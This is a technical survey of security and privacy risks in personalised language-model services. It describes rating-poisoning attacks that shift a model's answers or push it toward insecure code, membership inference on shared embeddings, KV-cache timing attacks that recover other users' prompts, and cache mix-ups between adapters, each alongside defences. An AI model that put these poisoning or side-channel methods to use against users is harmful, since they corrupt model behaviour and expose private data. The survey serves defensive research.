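The attack works much better when the model has to choose between two statements than when it answers freely. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, of which the attacker supplied up to 40%, the model's free answers went back to what they had been before the attack, except in the case of insecure code. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. For a coding assistant, a few hundred ratings are therefore a more serious threat than the results for fictional animals imply.

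Honest ratings diluted the attack only a little. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's ratings all pushing the model in one direction, while honest ratings about other subjects neither help nor oppose them. But Zephyr had already trained on the dataset that represented the honest users, so it had little left to learn from those ratings. Ratings from real users who ask about the same subject and reward correct answers might counter the attack better. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The original paper reports the 73% for 1,000 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, but the revised version reports it for a ratio of one to a hundred, which would mean only 100 poisoned ratings.

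Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the change. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60% in the experiments with false facts.

The revised version of *LLM Hypnosis*, from 2026, also tests direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With 10% poisoned data, Hilel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in the two-choice test and false statements in 5% of free answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but it is far below 51% to 65%. They also found that a Qwen model of the same size, and some stronger models, could be induced to produce the false statements. The attack requires this step, but it doesn't show that training would make those models repeat the statements. They contacted major providers, whose systems may have safeguards that open models lack, but report no replies.

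None of these experiments involved personal modules. But the researchers trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter instead of changing all the weights, and this adapter stood in for the update that every user would receive. The result is therefore also relevant to personalised systems that train one adapter on everyone's data.

### Keeping false ratings out of the shared model

The provider can prevent this by using Ana's ratings only to train Ana's module. A false rating then affects only the person who gave it, but the base model no longer improves from its users' ratings.

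Another option is to train the base model without ratings from outside. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours those that score better than the rest. As *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, an attacker who works through preference labels then has nothing to poison. This protection only holds if a trusted provider runs the whole process, since other researchers have poisoned GRPO where untrusted machines generate the answers. Personalisation also still needs information from users, because a fixed rule can be used to check the result of a calculation but not to find out whether Ana prefers short answers.

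A provider that does learn from ratings can monitor them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends tracking how fast ratings arrive, whether they come in bursts or at fixed intervals, and whether their distribution suddenly changes. A sudden 400% increase in five-star ratings for one tool, all from a single region, would be a warning sign. It is unclear how well such checks would detect a few hundred ratings among the many a large service receives.

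Later research has studied related attacks more often than it has repeated this one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, studies an attacker who alters preference labels in a fixed dataset. Its tests used synthetic data and a public dataset of human preferences. The success of one of its two attacks depended sharply on a penalty parameter in that attack.

### What a shared representation reveals

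Some systems divide a model into a large shared part, called a *representation*, and a small layer for each user. The representation turns each photo or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the user's layer turns the embedding into that user's result. Training adjusts the representation using everyone's data and each layer using only one user's data. This lets users with only a few examples benefit from what the system learned from others.

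*Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) tests whether someone who can obtain embeddings from the shared part can tell whose data trained it. The paper compares a strong attacker, who has some of the exact photos or posts the system would have trained on if it had used that person's data, with a weak attacker, who has only other photos or posts from the same person. Neither can see the personal layers. The attack works because training leaves statistical patterns among the embeddings of a person's data that differ from the patterns for someone whose data was not used.

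The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the attacker's accuracy on participants and on non-participants, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Data | What the attacker tries to detect | Strong attacker | Weak attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, photos of celebrities | A person | 80.0% | 52.4% |
| FEMNIST, handwritten characters | A writer | 61.1% | 53.2% |
| Stack Overflow, posts about programming | An author | 98.7% | 58.2% |
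| Stack Overflow | A topic | 87.0% | 85.9% |

On CelebA, fresh photos were almost useless to the attacker, though the system had trained on only 22 photos of each of 256 people. Posts revealed more about their authors than photos did about the people in them, possibly because each person tends to write about the same things; the median Stack Overflow author covered only about 31 of the 256 topics. When the attacker was looking for a topic instead of a person, fresh posts worked nearly as well as those used in training, because the model had to learn to recognise the topic.

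Balanced accuracy doesn't show how useful the attack would be for finding a few participants among many people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people took part in the training, and the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, which means wrongly accusing about 99 of the other 9,900. On the Stack Overflow data, the strong attacker would then identify about 98 participants, and about half of its accusations would be right. The weak attacker would identify about eight, and less than a tenth of its accusations would be right.

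Abascal and colleagues also analysed a simpler case in which the shared part is just the average of everyone's data. Each of T people contributes N samples, and each sample is a list of d numbers. The people's individual averages vary around the common average with variance τ² in each number, and a person's samples vary around that person's own average with variance σ². The attacker measures how strongly the samples in hand correlate with the published average. For someone who didn't take part, the expected score is 0. For a participant it is

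strong attacker: (d/T)(τ² + σ²/N)

weak attacker: (d/T)τ²

The term τ² reflects what is typical of the person, which fresh samples also show. The extra term, σ²/N, comes from the particular samples that went into the average. More participants weaken both signals. With d = T, N = 8 and both variances equal to 1, the strong attacker's score is 1.125 and the weak attacker's is 1. The gap between the attackers was much larger in the experiments with neural networks, especially where each person had few samples. Those networks also leaked more as the difference between their errors on familiar and unfamiliar people grew. Similarly, models that memorise their training data are more vulnerable to other privacy attacks.

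The language models were small by current standards, with 29 and 41 million parameters, and they sorted posts by topic instead of writing text. The attacker also needs the embeddings, which an ordinary chat service doesn't show its users. The risk is more direct if a provider sends the shared part to every user's device.

### Differential privacy for whole users

One possible defence that Abascal and colleagues name is *user-level differential privacy*, which limits how much the result of training can depend on any one person. Take two collections of data, S and S′, that are identical except for everything that one user contributed. A training method A with some randomness in it satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results B,

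P[A(S) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ B] + δ

Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε = 1, then e^ε is about 2.7, so a result that has a 10% chance when Ben's data replace Ana's can have at most about a 27% chance, plus δ, with Ana's data. The inequality also holds with S and S′ exchanged, so the chance with Ana's data can't fall below about 3.7%, apart from a small correction for δ.

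This guarantee limits every attack on the shared part, however much the attacker knows. If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of non-participants can identify at most 2.7% of participants, whereas the strong attacker in the Stack Overflow test identified 98.5%. The attacker's balanced accuracy can't exceed e/(1 + e), or about 73%. But with ε = 8, that limit rises above 99.9%, so the guarantee alone would rule out almost nothing. The guarantee also limits how much one user can change the shared part, whether or not that user is honest.

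Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, give a method for training a shared representation with this guarantee. In their model, the ideal weights for user i are

wᵢ = Uvᵢ

where U is a matrix with d rows and k columns that everybody shares, and vᵢ is a list of only k personal numbers. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends U to all users.
2. Each user fits vᵢ to some of their own data, then uses other data to compute how U should change.
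3. The server limits the size of each user's proposed change, averages the changes, adds random noise and updates U.
4. After the last round, each user fits a final vᵢ and keeps it private.

Limiting the size of each change restricts any one user's influence, and the noise hides what remains. The limits are not enough on their own, since the attacks by Abascal and colleagues succeeded against models that used them without the noise. The noise needed is proportional to 1/(nε), where n is the number of users, so doubling the number of users halves the noise needed for a given ε.

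The guarantee protects Ana from other users who receive U, but not from the server, which receives her proposed changes before it adds the noise, or from anyone who obtains her personal numbers.

Snedeker and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss of accuracy. If each user has m examples, the error above that of the best possible solution is at most about

d²k/(n²ε²) + d/(nm) + k/m

This leaves out logarithms, constants and a factor that depends on how much the users differ. The term with ε is the error added by privacy, and it is about dk times smaller than in the best earlier result. With d = 50, k = 2 and ε = 1, it is about 0.00001 for 20,000 users but 0.125 for 200. Privacy of this kind therefore adds much less error in a large service than in a small one.

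The accuracy result depends on narrow assumptions. The true relationship must be linear apart from noise, and the method must minimise squared errors. The input features must be uncorrelated, have equal variance and rarely take extreme values. The users must also differ enough for their data to reveal all k shared directions. The only experiment used synthetic data, with 20,000 users and 50 features as in the example above, and ε between 1 and 8.

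A second theorem covers yes-or-no classification with far weaker assumptions about the data, and its error limit doesn't depend on d. But its method searches a set of candidate matrices that grows exponentially with their size, so the theorem shows what is possible without giving a practical algorithm. Snedeker and colleagues list correlated features and other measures of error as open problems. The accuracy results don't cover a language model's adapters, because the model isn't linear.

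### Pooled pieces and common bases

Per-Pcs builds a new user's adapter from pieces of other users' adapters, which gives a few users wide influence. By default, it groups users by their histories and chooses the most active person in each group as a sharer. The 50 sharers' weights shape everyone else's adapters. Tan and colleagues warn that bias in one user's data could spread through the community this way.

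The paper also describes sharing as safe for the people who share, partly because they can release only some of an adapter's pieces. Releasing 20% of the pieces worked about as well as releasing all of them, but these experiments measured the quality of the answers. The paper reports no test of what a piece reveals about the person whose history produced it. Releasing fewer pieces probably reveals less, but nobody appears to have measured how much less.

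*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRATK, the closest published attack, which merges a malicious adapter with useful ones. However, LoRATK involves task adapters, and the attacker supplies a complete adapter. No published attack appears to target a pool of personal pieces.

A common basis connects users less visibly. A method called Compress then Serve saves memory by finding a set of directions, the basis, that describes hundreds of finished adapters reasonably well, and storing each adapter as a small set of numbers relative to these directions. Adding or removing a user means computing the basis again. Another method, Share, updates the basis as each new user's data arrive. According to *Pin Once, Swap Light* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this silently changes the representations of all existing users. Ana's assistant could then behave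 slightly differently because Ben joined.

Li and colleagues also write that deriving a basis from private adapters may raise concerns about data isolation. They report no attack, and the work they cite for the concern is about systems of several cooperating AI agents. No published work has shown that either the pieces or the bases leak a user's data, though both have prompted concern.

Their own method, SALT, keeps private data out of the shared part. The provider trains a common adapter W̄ for a field such as mathematics, using only public data, and then freezes it. Each user trains a tiny adapter δᵢ on private data, so the complete update is

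ΔWᵢ = W̄ + δᵢ

Ben's data can change only his personal adapter, δ, and the common adapter, W̄, can't reveal private data that it never learned from. With Mistral-7B as the base model, SALT's rank-1 personal adapter on top of the common one solved 56.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. An ordinary rank-16 adapter, 16 times as large as the personal one, solved 53.9%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice questions, SALT did slightly worse, at 34.3% compared with 34.8%. Li and colleagues tested adapters for mathematics and programming tasks, so we don't yet know whether such a small adapter can capture one person's preferences equally well.

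## Can response times reveal another user's prompt?

If a server reuses cached work across users, its response times can reveal that someone has already sent a particular text. Recovering a text that the observer doesn't know is much harder. Researchers have done it mainly in controlled settings, and a team that audited commercial services in 2024 tried and failed. Giving each user a separate cache prevents both but slows responses somewhat, and several newer defences try to reduce that slowdown.

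### Why a familiar opening gets a faster answer

When a prompt's opening is already in the prefix cache, the server doesn't have to compute its keys and values again, so the answer starts sooner. The time to the first token is roughly

T ≈ a + b(L − c)

where L is the number of tokens in the prompt, c is the number found in the cache, a is a fixed overhead, and b is the time the model needs per token. A match on c tokens therefore saves about bc.

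Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the saving with a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 data-centre GPU. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7. The two uncached times imply that b is about 0.07 milliseconds, so caching a block of 16 tokens saves only about a millisecond, while caching the longer opening saves more than a hundred. The effect also appears with other software and chips. On an Apple computer running llama.cpp, caching 781 tokens cut the time from 1,861 to 173 milliseconds.

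This makes the cache a *side channel*, which leaks information through the server's behaviour instead of its answers. Suppose Ben shares a cache with other users and sends a text for the first time. If his answer starts unusually soon, somebody else has probably sent a prompt with the same opening. He doesn't learn who sent it unless the text identifies them.

A profile that the server places in the prompt is part of this text. Ana's profile usually follows the assistant's standard instructions, which are the same for everyone, so only a match that continues into the profile would reveal something about her.

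Having different adapters also prevents users from sharing cache entries, but only if the cache key includes the adapter's identifier, as it does in vLLM. This doesn't protect users who share an adapter or have only a text profile.

The experiments below used material such as system prompts, medical questions, conversations containing personal data, and random text. None appears to have tested stored preference profiles or per-user adapters.

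### The first attacks and the 2024 audit

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reported for the first time that shared caches in language-model servers leak confidential system prompts and other users' prompts through timing. It covered the KV cache and the *semantic cache*, which stores finished answers and returns them for questions that are similar enough. InputSnatch (2024) studied prompts built from a template the attacker already knows. According to Addagada, it recovered the name of a disease in 62% of cases and a description of symptoms in 13.5%, under realistic limits on time and requests.

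The PromptPeek attack followed in 2025, in *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the security conference NDSS. It targets servers that share cached state among users who have no reason to trust one another. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on defences, reports that PromptPeek recovered a user's input in 99% of cases, a prompt template in 98% and a whole prompt in 95%, using between 148 and 306 requests for each token recovered. For the attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, it reports a success rate of 89% and about 113 requests per token.

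These rates can't be compared directly, because the attackers had different goals and started with different knowledge. They are also weak evidence about commercial services. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the earliest attack ran locally, without network delays. It also relied on knowing what kind of prompt to expect and on clearing the cache between measurements. The researchers considered such simulated attacks unlikely to threaten real users at the time.

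In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested the services of 17 language model providers, using only their own accounts and prompts. They compared response times for prompts that could have been in the cache with times for prompts that could not, and counted a difference only if it would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tests. They distinguished between caches shared within one user's account, within an organisation, and among all customers.

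The researchers found caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven of these shared cached prompts among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the researchers found this sharing in an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached prompts only within an organisation, as both companies had documented. DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user, which the researchers could not detect from response times.

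Gu and colleagues found a clear signal only for long texts. They used prompts of 5,000 tokens, and their ability to recognise a cached prompt fell towards chance as the prompt or the matching part became shorter. They also tried to recover unknown prompts but failed, because a single wrong token ends the match and they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Each attempt also places the attacker's own text in the cache, which spoils later measurements. They did not rule out better attacks, especially where a known template leaves only a few personal details to guess.

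These findings describe the services as they were in 2024. Gu and colleagues informed the providers that October, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared. Fahey (2026) reports in *CacheProbe* that by 2026 most providers kept caches separate by account or organisation.

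### Many customers behind one account

Separation by organisation protects users only if the provider can tell the organisations apart. OpenRouter gives its customers access to many providers' models through a single service. By default, it forwards their requests under its own credentials, so a provider sees all of these customers as one organisation.

Fahey tested the consequences in November and December 2025, using one model from each of three providers. The tests compared direct access, OpenRouter's default mode, and a mode in which customers supply their own provider keys.

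| Provider | Two accounts, direct access | Two accounts, OpenRouter's default | Two accounts, own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Sharing in every response that reported a cache count | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing found from response times | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cached text in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

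The evidence for Groq came from its responses, which included the number of prompt tokens taken from the cache. The difference in response times fell short of Fahey's threshold. A provider that wants to hide cache matches therefore has to hide these counts as well. The result for OpenAI is weaker. Fahey had decided to count sharing as detected from the token counts only if more than half of the requests showed it. But the prompts were random and thousands of tokens long, so even a few matches between accounts are hard to explain without some sharing.

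The audit shows that one OpenRouter customer could detect that another had used the same text, but it did not recover anyone's prompt. Fahey cites Gu and colleagues as showing that token-by-token recovery is feasible, but Gu and colleagues reported that they could not do it.

This can happen even when the provider separates organisations correctly and the gateway only passes requests on. Fahey recommends that gateways send an identifier for each customer and that providers keep a separate cache for each identifier. OpenAI already accepts a value that influences which server handles a request, but this only reduces sharing, because two customers' requests can still reach the same server. Customers can also use their own provider keys, though they lose some of the gateway's convenience and price advantages.

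OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but had not replied further when the paper was written. The problem may extend beyond OpenRouter. KeyPooling, a study listed in Promptfoo's database of attack research, observed reuse between customers in five gateway configurations, all of which deliberately pooled their customers. The same conditions could arise in a personalised assistant whose developer sends every user's profile to a provider under one account.

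### A flaw in vLLM with a low rating

The same side channel also affected people who run their own servers. In May 2025 vLLM's developers published an advisory, listed in OSV as *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*. They had tested a 70-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU, with the cache set to use very small blocks. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cached request looks more like a match than a randomly chosen uncached one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.571 with one matching token, barely better than guessing, and 0.99 with eight.

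OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10. The score reflects an attack that works over a network but is difficult, needs an account, and depends on something another user does. The attack can expose a limited amount of information but can't change data or stop the service.

The record lists the flaw as fixed in version 0.9.0. According to Addagada, vLLM 0.9 also introduced cache salts. They are optional, so if an operator upgrades but never sets one, all users of a model still share a cache.

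Later versions also dropped support for single-token blocks, and the default is now 16 tokens. The server reuses nothing until a whole block matches, so guessing free text is infeasible. Addagada puts the number of possible 16-token blocks at about 10⁸³. However, larger blocks don't protect a prompt that follows a known template except for one field, because an attacker then has to guess only that field. A profile that an assistant fills in from a fixed form would probably be easier to guess than one written in free prose.

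### Busy servers blur the signal

Many of the published success rates come from quiet machines. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the signal on a vLLM server that real people were using, with an 8-billion-parameter model. The study used its own test prompts and did not try to recover anyone else's. It expressed the strength of the signal as

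d = (mean time without a match − mean time with a match) / s

where s is the typical variation in the times. A cache match saves about the same amount of work on a busy server as on a quiet one, but queues and changing batches make s larger, so d falls.

With only the server's normal traffic, d was 0.78. Two programs that sent a steady stream of extra requests reduced it to 0.21. Four programs brought it to 0.14 and eight to 0.08, but these further drops were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the drop came when the steady extra traffic began. On a larger installation with two GPUs, d fell from 3.42 to 0.51.

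More traffic did not always mean a weaker signal. In a longer experiment, the AUC was 0.650 with normal traffic, 0.531 when other test requests were active for about 61% of the measurement time, and 0.574 when they were active almost constantly. Abu Bakar suggests that irregular traffic disturbs comparisons more than a constant load does. The evidence for this is only correlational, since the study did not record how the server scheduled its work.

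Repeating the comparison restores some of the lost accuracy. With normal traffic, one comparison gave the right answer 69.5% of the time, which implies that the majority result of nine comparisons would be right 89.5% of the time. At the weakest point, the figures were 52.5% and 56.2%. Abu Bakar concludes that load is not a defence, because operators don't control it and it may disappear at night. Two tests with SGLang were inconclusive, partly because its GPU was already busy with other work.

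A busy server also discards cached text sooner. According to Abu Bakar, PromptPeek recovered shorter pieces of prompts once there were more than about 200 simultaneous users, because the server was clearing cached text to free memory.

### Four defences compared

Cache salts and Addagada's proposed KVGov system stop users from sharing cached state. Chu and colleagues' SafeKV lets them share it only for text that the system classifies as harmless. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) lets users share all cached state but delays answers when someone appears to be guessing another user's prompt.

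| Defence | Mechanism | Protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache salt | Requests reuse cached blocks only if they carry the same salt | No matches between users with different salts | Users with different salts can't reuse each other's work |
| KVGov | The server derives each user's salt from a secret and the user's verified identity | As for salts, and users can't work out one another's salts | As for salts; a cheaper variant exists only as a design |
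| SafeKV | Text stays private until automatic checks clear it for sharing | In tests, attackers could not reliably recognise matches in over 94% of time windows | The checks need computing power, and a wrong decision exposes private text for a time |
| Mirage | The gateway delays answers after too many different guesses | Three published attacks succeeded in at most 0.4% of cases | Slower answers once delays begin; the first guess is not delayed |

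### Salts and the price of separate caches

vLLM adds the salt to the cache key of a prompt's first block. All later keys depend on that one, so two prompts with different salts can't match anywhere. An operator can give every user a salt, or give one to a team whose members trust each other. The protection fails if a shared store behind the server leaves the salt out of its own key.

Users with different salts cannot reuse each other's cached work, although the documentation describes salts as protection "without compromising performance". Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small, because different people rarely send long prompts with the same opening. Chu and colleagues found that reuse between users was 25% in one collection of conversations and 9% in another. Reuse within one user's requests was 7% in the first collection and 31% in the second. When they gave each user a separate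 cache, the time to the first token rose by 2% to 9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

KVGov addresses the question of who chooses the salt. The server computes it with HMAC, a hash function that needs a secret key:

σ = HMAC(secret, user's identity)
h₀ = H(σ ‖ first block)

Here h₀ is the cache key of the first block, H is the ordinary hash function, and ‖ means that the server joins the two values. Ben can't compute Ana's salt because he doesn't know the secret, and he can't claim her identity without passing the login. Computing the salt takes about a microsecond.

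Addagada tested KVGov only in simulation. Three attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and 0% with it, but Addagada describes both results as controls that follow from how the simulation works. The argument that KVGov works depends on the properties of the hash function. The simulation is more informative about weaker measures. When the cache was cleared after each session, two of the attacks still succeeded 19.5% and 9.8% of the time. Random delays almost stopped the simulated PromptPeek attack but had no effect on InputSnatch.

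Addagada also proposes adding the salt only where private text begins. Users of a personalised assistant could then share the cache for its standard instructions while their profiles stayed separate. For 2,000 tokens of instructions followed by 119 private ones, the estimated time to the first token is 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 if everything is in the cache and 149.6 if nothing is. This would keep about 93% of the time saved by full caching. With 1,500 tokens of instructions, it would keep 63%. Nobody has measured this variant, and vLLM's salt always applies from the first block. The operator would also have to identify correctly where the private text starts.

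Salts don't protect a semantic cache, because it looks for similar questions instead of identical keys. The operator has to keep a separate collection of stored answers for each user.

### Sharing only harmless text

SafeKV marks every new block as private to the user who created it. Three checks then decide in the background whether others may reuse it:

1. Fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses and identity numbers.
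2. A language model with 1 billion parameters looks for private information that has no fixed format.
3. If the small model is unsure, the main model examines the text together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests get this far.

Because the checks run separately, they don't delay the answer. A slow decision only postpones sharing.

In tests with conversations that contained personal data, separate caches increased the time to the first token by 50% with one large Qwen model and by 118% with DeepSeek-R1. SafeKV reduced these increases to 12% and 34%. With SafeKV, the server also processed between 1.36 and 2.66 times as many tokens per second as it did with separate caches.

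The defence depends on recognising what is private. The rules alone were right less than 40% of the time. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary examples, but only roughly 50% accurate when privacy depended on a longer context. Strong main models raised the latter figure to above 90%, but they receive only the cases the small model is unsure about, so they can't correct its confident mistakes. Preferences may be particularly difficult to recognise as private, because a sentence about liking short answers and spicy food contains no name or number but could still be a recognisable part of somebody's profile.

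SafeKV has a second safeguard that monitors how people use each shared block and makes the block private again if the pattern looks suspicious. In a test, this reduced the attacker's AUC to about 0.5. However, the paper gives conflicting accounts of what triggers the safeguard. Both use the ratio of different users to matches, but in one passage an unusually high ratio is suspicious, and in another a persistently low one is. This makes it hard to judge how the safeguard would treat text that suddenly becomes popular for innocent reasons.

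### Hiding matches with delays

The operator marks certain openings as sensitive, such as those of all requests sent to a medical service. Mirage counts how many different continuations a user tries after such an opening, so it doesn't have to decide whether each request contains a secret. Someone guessing another user's prompt needs to try many more continuations than an ordinary user does. By default, Mirage starts adding delays when a user tries a second continuation soon after the first.

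From then on, the gateway holds back answers until they look like answers to uncached prompts. If t is the real time to the first token and Q is a time that about 97% of recent uncached requests did not exceed, with a safety margin added, the user sees

max(t, Q)

The gateway delays all later tokens by the same amount, since holding back only the first would make the next few arrive in a revealing burst. It also shuffles the order of answers that are waiting together. The GPU still uses the cache and can work on other requests during the delay.

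Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against the attacks from *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, InputSnatch and OptiLeak, a 2026 attack that uses the order in which answers return. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 92.4%, 59.4% and 68.8% of cases respectively on a 14-billion-parameter model. Mirage cut these rates to 0.2%, 0.4% and 0%, and salts cut all three to 0%. The main tests ran one request at a time, which gives the attacker an unusually clear signal. Even so, the first attack succeeded only 6.2% of the time on a model with 1.8 billion parameters, because small models save less time when they reuse text.

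Mirage's advantage over salts is speed. When 64 users' prompts began with the same sensitive text on a nearly full server, the first token took 611 milliseconds with Mirage and 1,858 with separate caches. An ordinary first visit to a sensitive text took 150 milliseconds with Mirage and 149 with no defence. The time with Mirage rose to 418 milliseconds only during an attack.

Each user needs a separate count. When Yan and Zhang used one count for everybody, Mirage wrongly classified normal use as guessing and delayed 93% of legitimate requests, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Separate counts removed these delays, but only in a simulation.

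### What Mirage's proof covers

Yan and Zhang describe Mirage as a provable defence. The proof limits what an observer can learn from delayed answers, under three assumptions:

1. The operator has marked the opening as sensitive, Mirage counts all the observer's guesses against that opening, and the delays have already begun.
2. Once the observer knows when the first token arrived, the timing of the later tokens gives no further information about whether there was a match.
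3. After the delay, the times to the first token for matches and non-matches differ by at most δ. If δ is 0, the two distributions are identical, and if it is 1, they don't overlap at all.

Under these assumptions, take any test that an observer might apply to the timing of one answer. The rate at which it correctly reports a match can exceed its rate of false alarms by at most δ. One answer also reveals at most δ bits of information about whether the text was in the cache. If the observer can repeat the measurement R times independently, the limit on the difference between the two rates becomes

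1 − (1 − δ)ᴿ

The proof doesn't establish that δ is small. A further result shows that δ is at most the sum of 0.03, the error in estimating how long uncached requests take, and the chance that a cached answer is slower than Q. The last two depend on the server, so they must be measured.

Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06, based on a classifier with an AUC of 0.53. This is a weak basis for a guarantee, because a better classifier might find a larger difference and their formula is meant for accuracy, not AUC. Another of their classifiers reached an AUC of 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model, which would give a δ of 0.26 by the same calculation.

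Repeated measurements weaken the guarantee further. The paper calls their effect negligible, but with δ = 0.06 and 20 repetitions the limit rises to 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 0.71. The classifier that scored 0.53 used 20 measurements per candidate, so the leak in that test was far smaller than the proof allows. The strongest evidence for Mirage is therefore experimental.

The limit on δ also doesn't apply to answers that Mirage sends before the delays begin. Yan and Zhang show that an attacker's chance of success with these is at most the number of undelayed guesses times the chance that the best guess is right. This bound is negligible for a long passage of free text, but if a profile entry has four equally likely values, one guess has a 25% chance of being right. An operator can delay the first answer too, but this lengthens an ordinary first visit from 150 to 417 milliseconds.

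With the default settings, a user who stops guessing when the delays begin can make another undelayed guess about 138 seconds later. Yan and Zhang argue that other traffic will usually have pushed the sensitive text out of the cache by then. In an idealised test where the text stayed cached, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. They advise operators to make the waiting period longer than the cache's lifetime. Chu and colleagues list lifetimes from five minutes at Anthropic to hours or days at DeepSeek, so the default would often be too short.

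Finally, the proof covers only timing, not the length of answers, patterns in network traffic or direct access to the cache. A delay also wouldn't hide the cache counts that revealed sharing at Groq.

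## Can a server fault give one user another user's data or preferences?

A server fault can show one user another user's data or generate one user's answers with another user's adapter, even if nobody attacks the server. Researchers and developers have found such faults in caches, in the code that runs batches on the GPU, and in the ordinary software around the model. Most of the evidence comes from tests, but in March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed real users other people's chat titles and some of their payment details.

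### Why cached state belongs to one adapter

The prefix cache stores a key and a value for every token, and both depend on the weights as well as the text. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, write this out for a model with a LoRA adapter. If x is the list of numbers that enters a layer for one token, then

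k = (Wₖ + Δₖ)x
v = (Wᵥ + Δᵥ)x

Wₖ and Wᵥ are the base model's matrices, and Δₖ and Δᵥ are the adapter's additions to them. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, let x = 2 and Wₖ = 3. If Ana's adapter adds 0.5 to Wₖ, her key is 2 × 3.5 = 7. If Ben's adapter subtracts 0.5, his key for the same token is 2 × 2.5 = 5. An adapter that doesn't change these two matrices still changes the keys and values in later layers, because it changes the first layer's output and therefore x in every later layer.

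Suppose Ben's request loads the cached state from Ana's request. The model then generates Ben's answer with his adapter, but uses prompt state computed with hers. The server reports no error because the cached values have the size and format it expects. Within a single server, vLLM prevents this by including the adapter's identifier in the cache key, but that protection can fail when several servers share a cache.

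### What a shared store leaves out of its key

A large service runs many copies of a model, called workers, each with its own prefix cache. A shared store outside the workers lets each one reuse prompt openings that others have already processed. When a worker doesn't find an opening in its own cache, a program called a connector computes a second cache key and looks it up in the store.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, audited the source code of three connectors for vLLM: LMCache, vLLM's filesystem store and its link to the Mooncake store. When vLLM computes keys and values, it has access to the tokens, the adapter, the cache salt and the exact weights in use. The connectors receive the tokens, the model's name, the cache's number format and some details of how the model is divided between GPUs, but none of them receives the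 adapter's identity, the salt, or the weights' version or precision (how many bits the server uses for each weight).

Two requests with the same tokens and the same model name can therefore get the same key even if their adapters differ. The store then returns whichever state it saved first. Song and colleagues call this provenance-blind reuse. Because separate teams wrote the three connectors, the researchers attribute the fault to the practice of identifying cached state by its text rather than to a mistake in one program.

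The problem was already partly known. One deployment guide tells operators to use a new section of the store whenever the weights, precision or adapters change, and a request to make LMCache's keys depend on the adapter was closed as "not planned". Song and colleagues reproduced the fault by running LMCache and the filesystem store, but for Mooncake they rely on the code alone.

Users who have only a text profile are safe from this particular mix-up, because their profile is part of the prompt text from which the connector computes the key.

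### Answers shaped by the wrong adapter

In the main experiments, one worker filled the store while using one adapter. A second worker, on another GPU, then requested the same text under a different adapter. The researchers compared the second worker's answers with those it gave when the store was switched off.

With one adapter trained for English and one for French, the second worker loaded the wrong state for all 30 test prompts, and 25 of its answers changed. Song and colleagues also used a task with right and wrong answers, because a changed answer isn't necessarily worse. They trained one adapter to label reviews as positive or negative and another to give the opposite labels. For the reversed adapter, the correct label for an enthusiastic review is "negative", so any influence from the normal adapter shows up as an error.

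On 100 short reviews, the reversed adapter's accuracy fell from 94% to 64% when it received the normal adapter's cached state. The fault turned 32 right answers into wrong ones and corrected two. On 200 longer film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 71.5%, and 28.5% of the answers carried the other adapter's label. Because the task has only two labels, the 28.5% probably includes ordinary mistakes, which the adapter made on 5.5% of these reviews without the fault.

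When the researchers replaced only the first quarter of the cached prompt, about 33 tokens, with the wrong state, accuracy fell from 92% to 76%. Replacing half, three quarters or all of it made no further difference.

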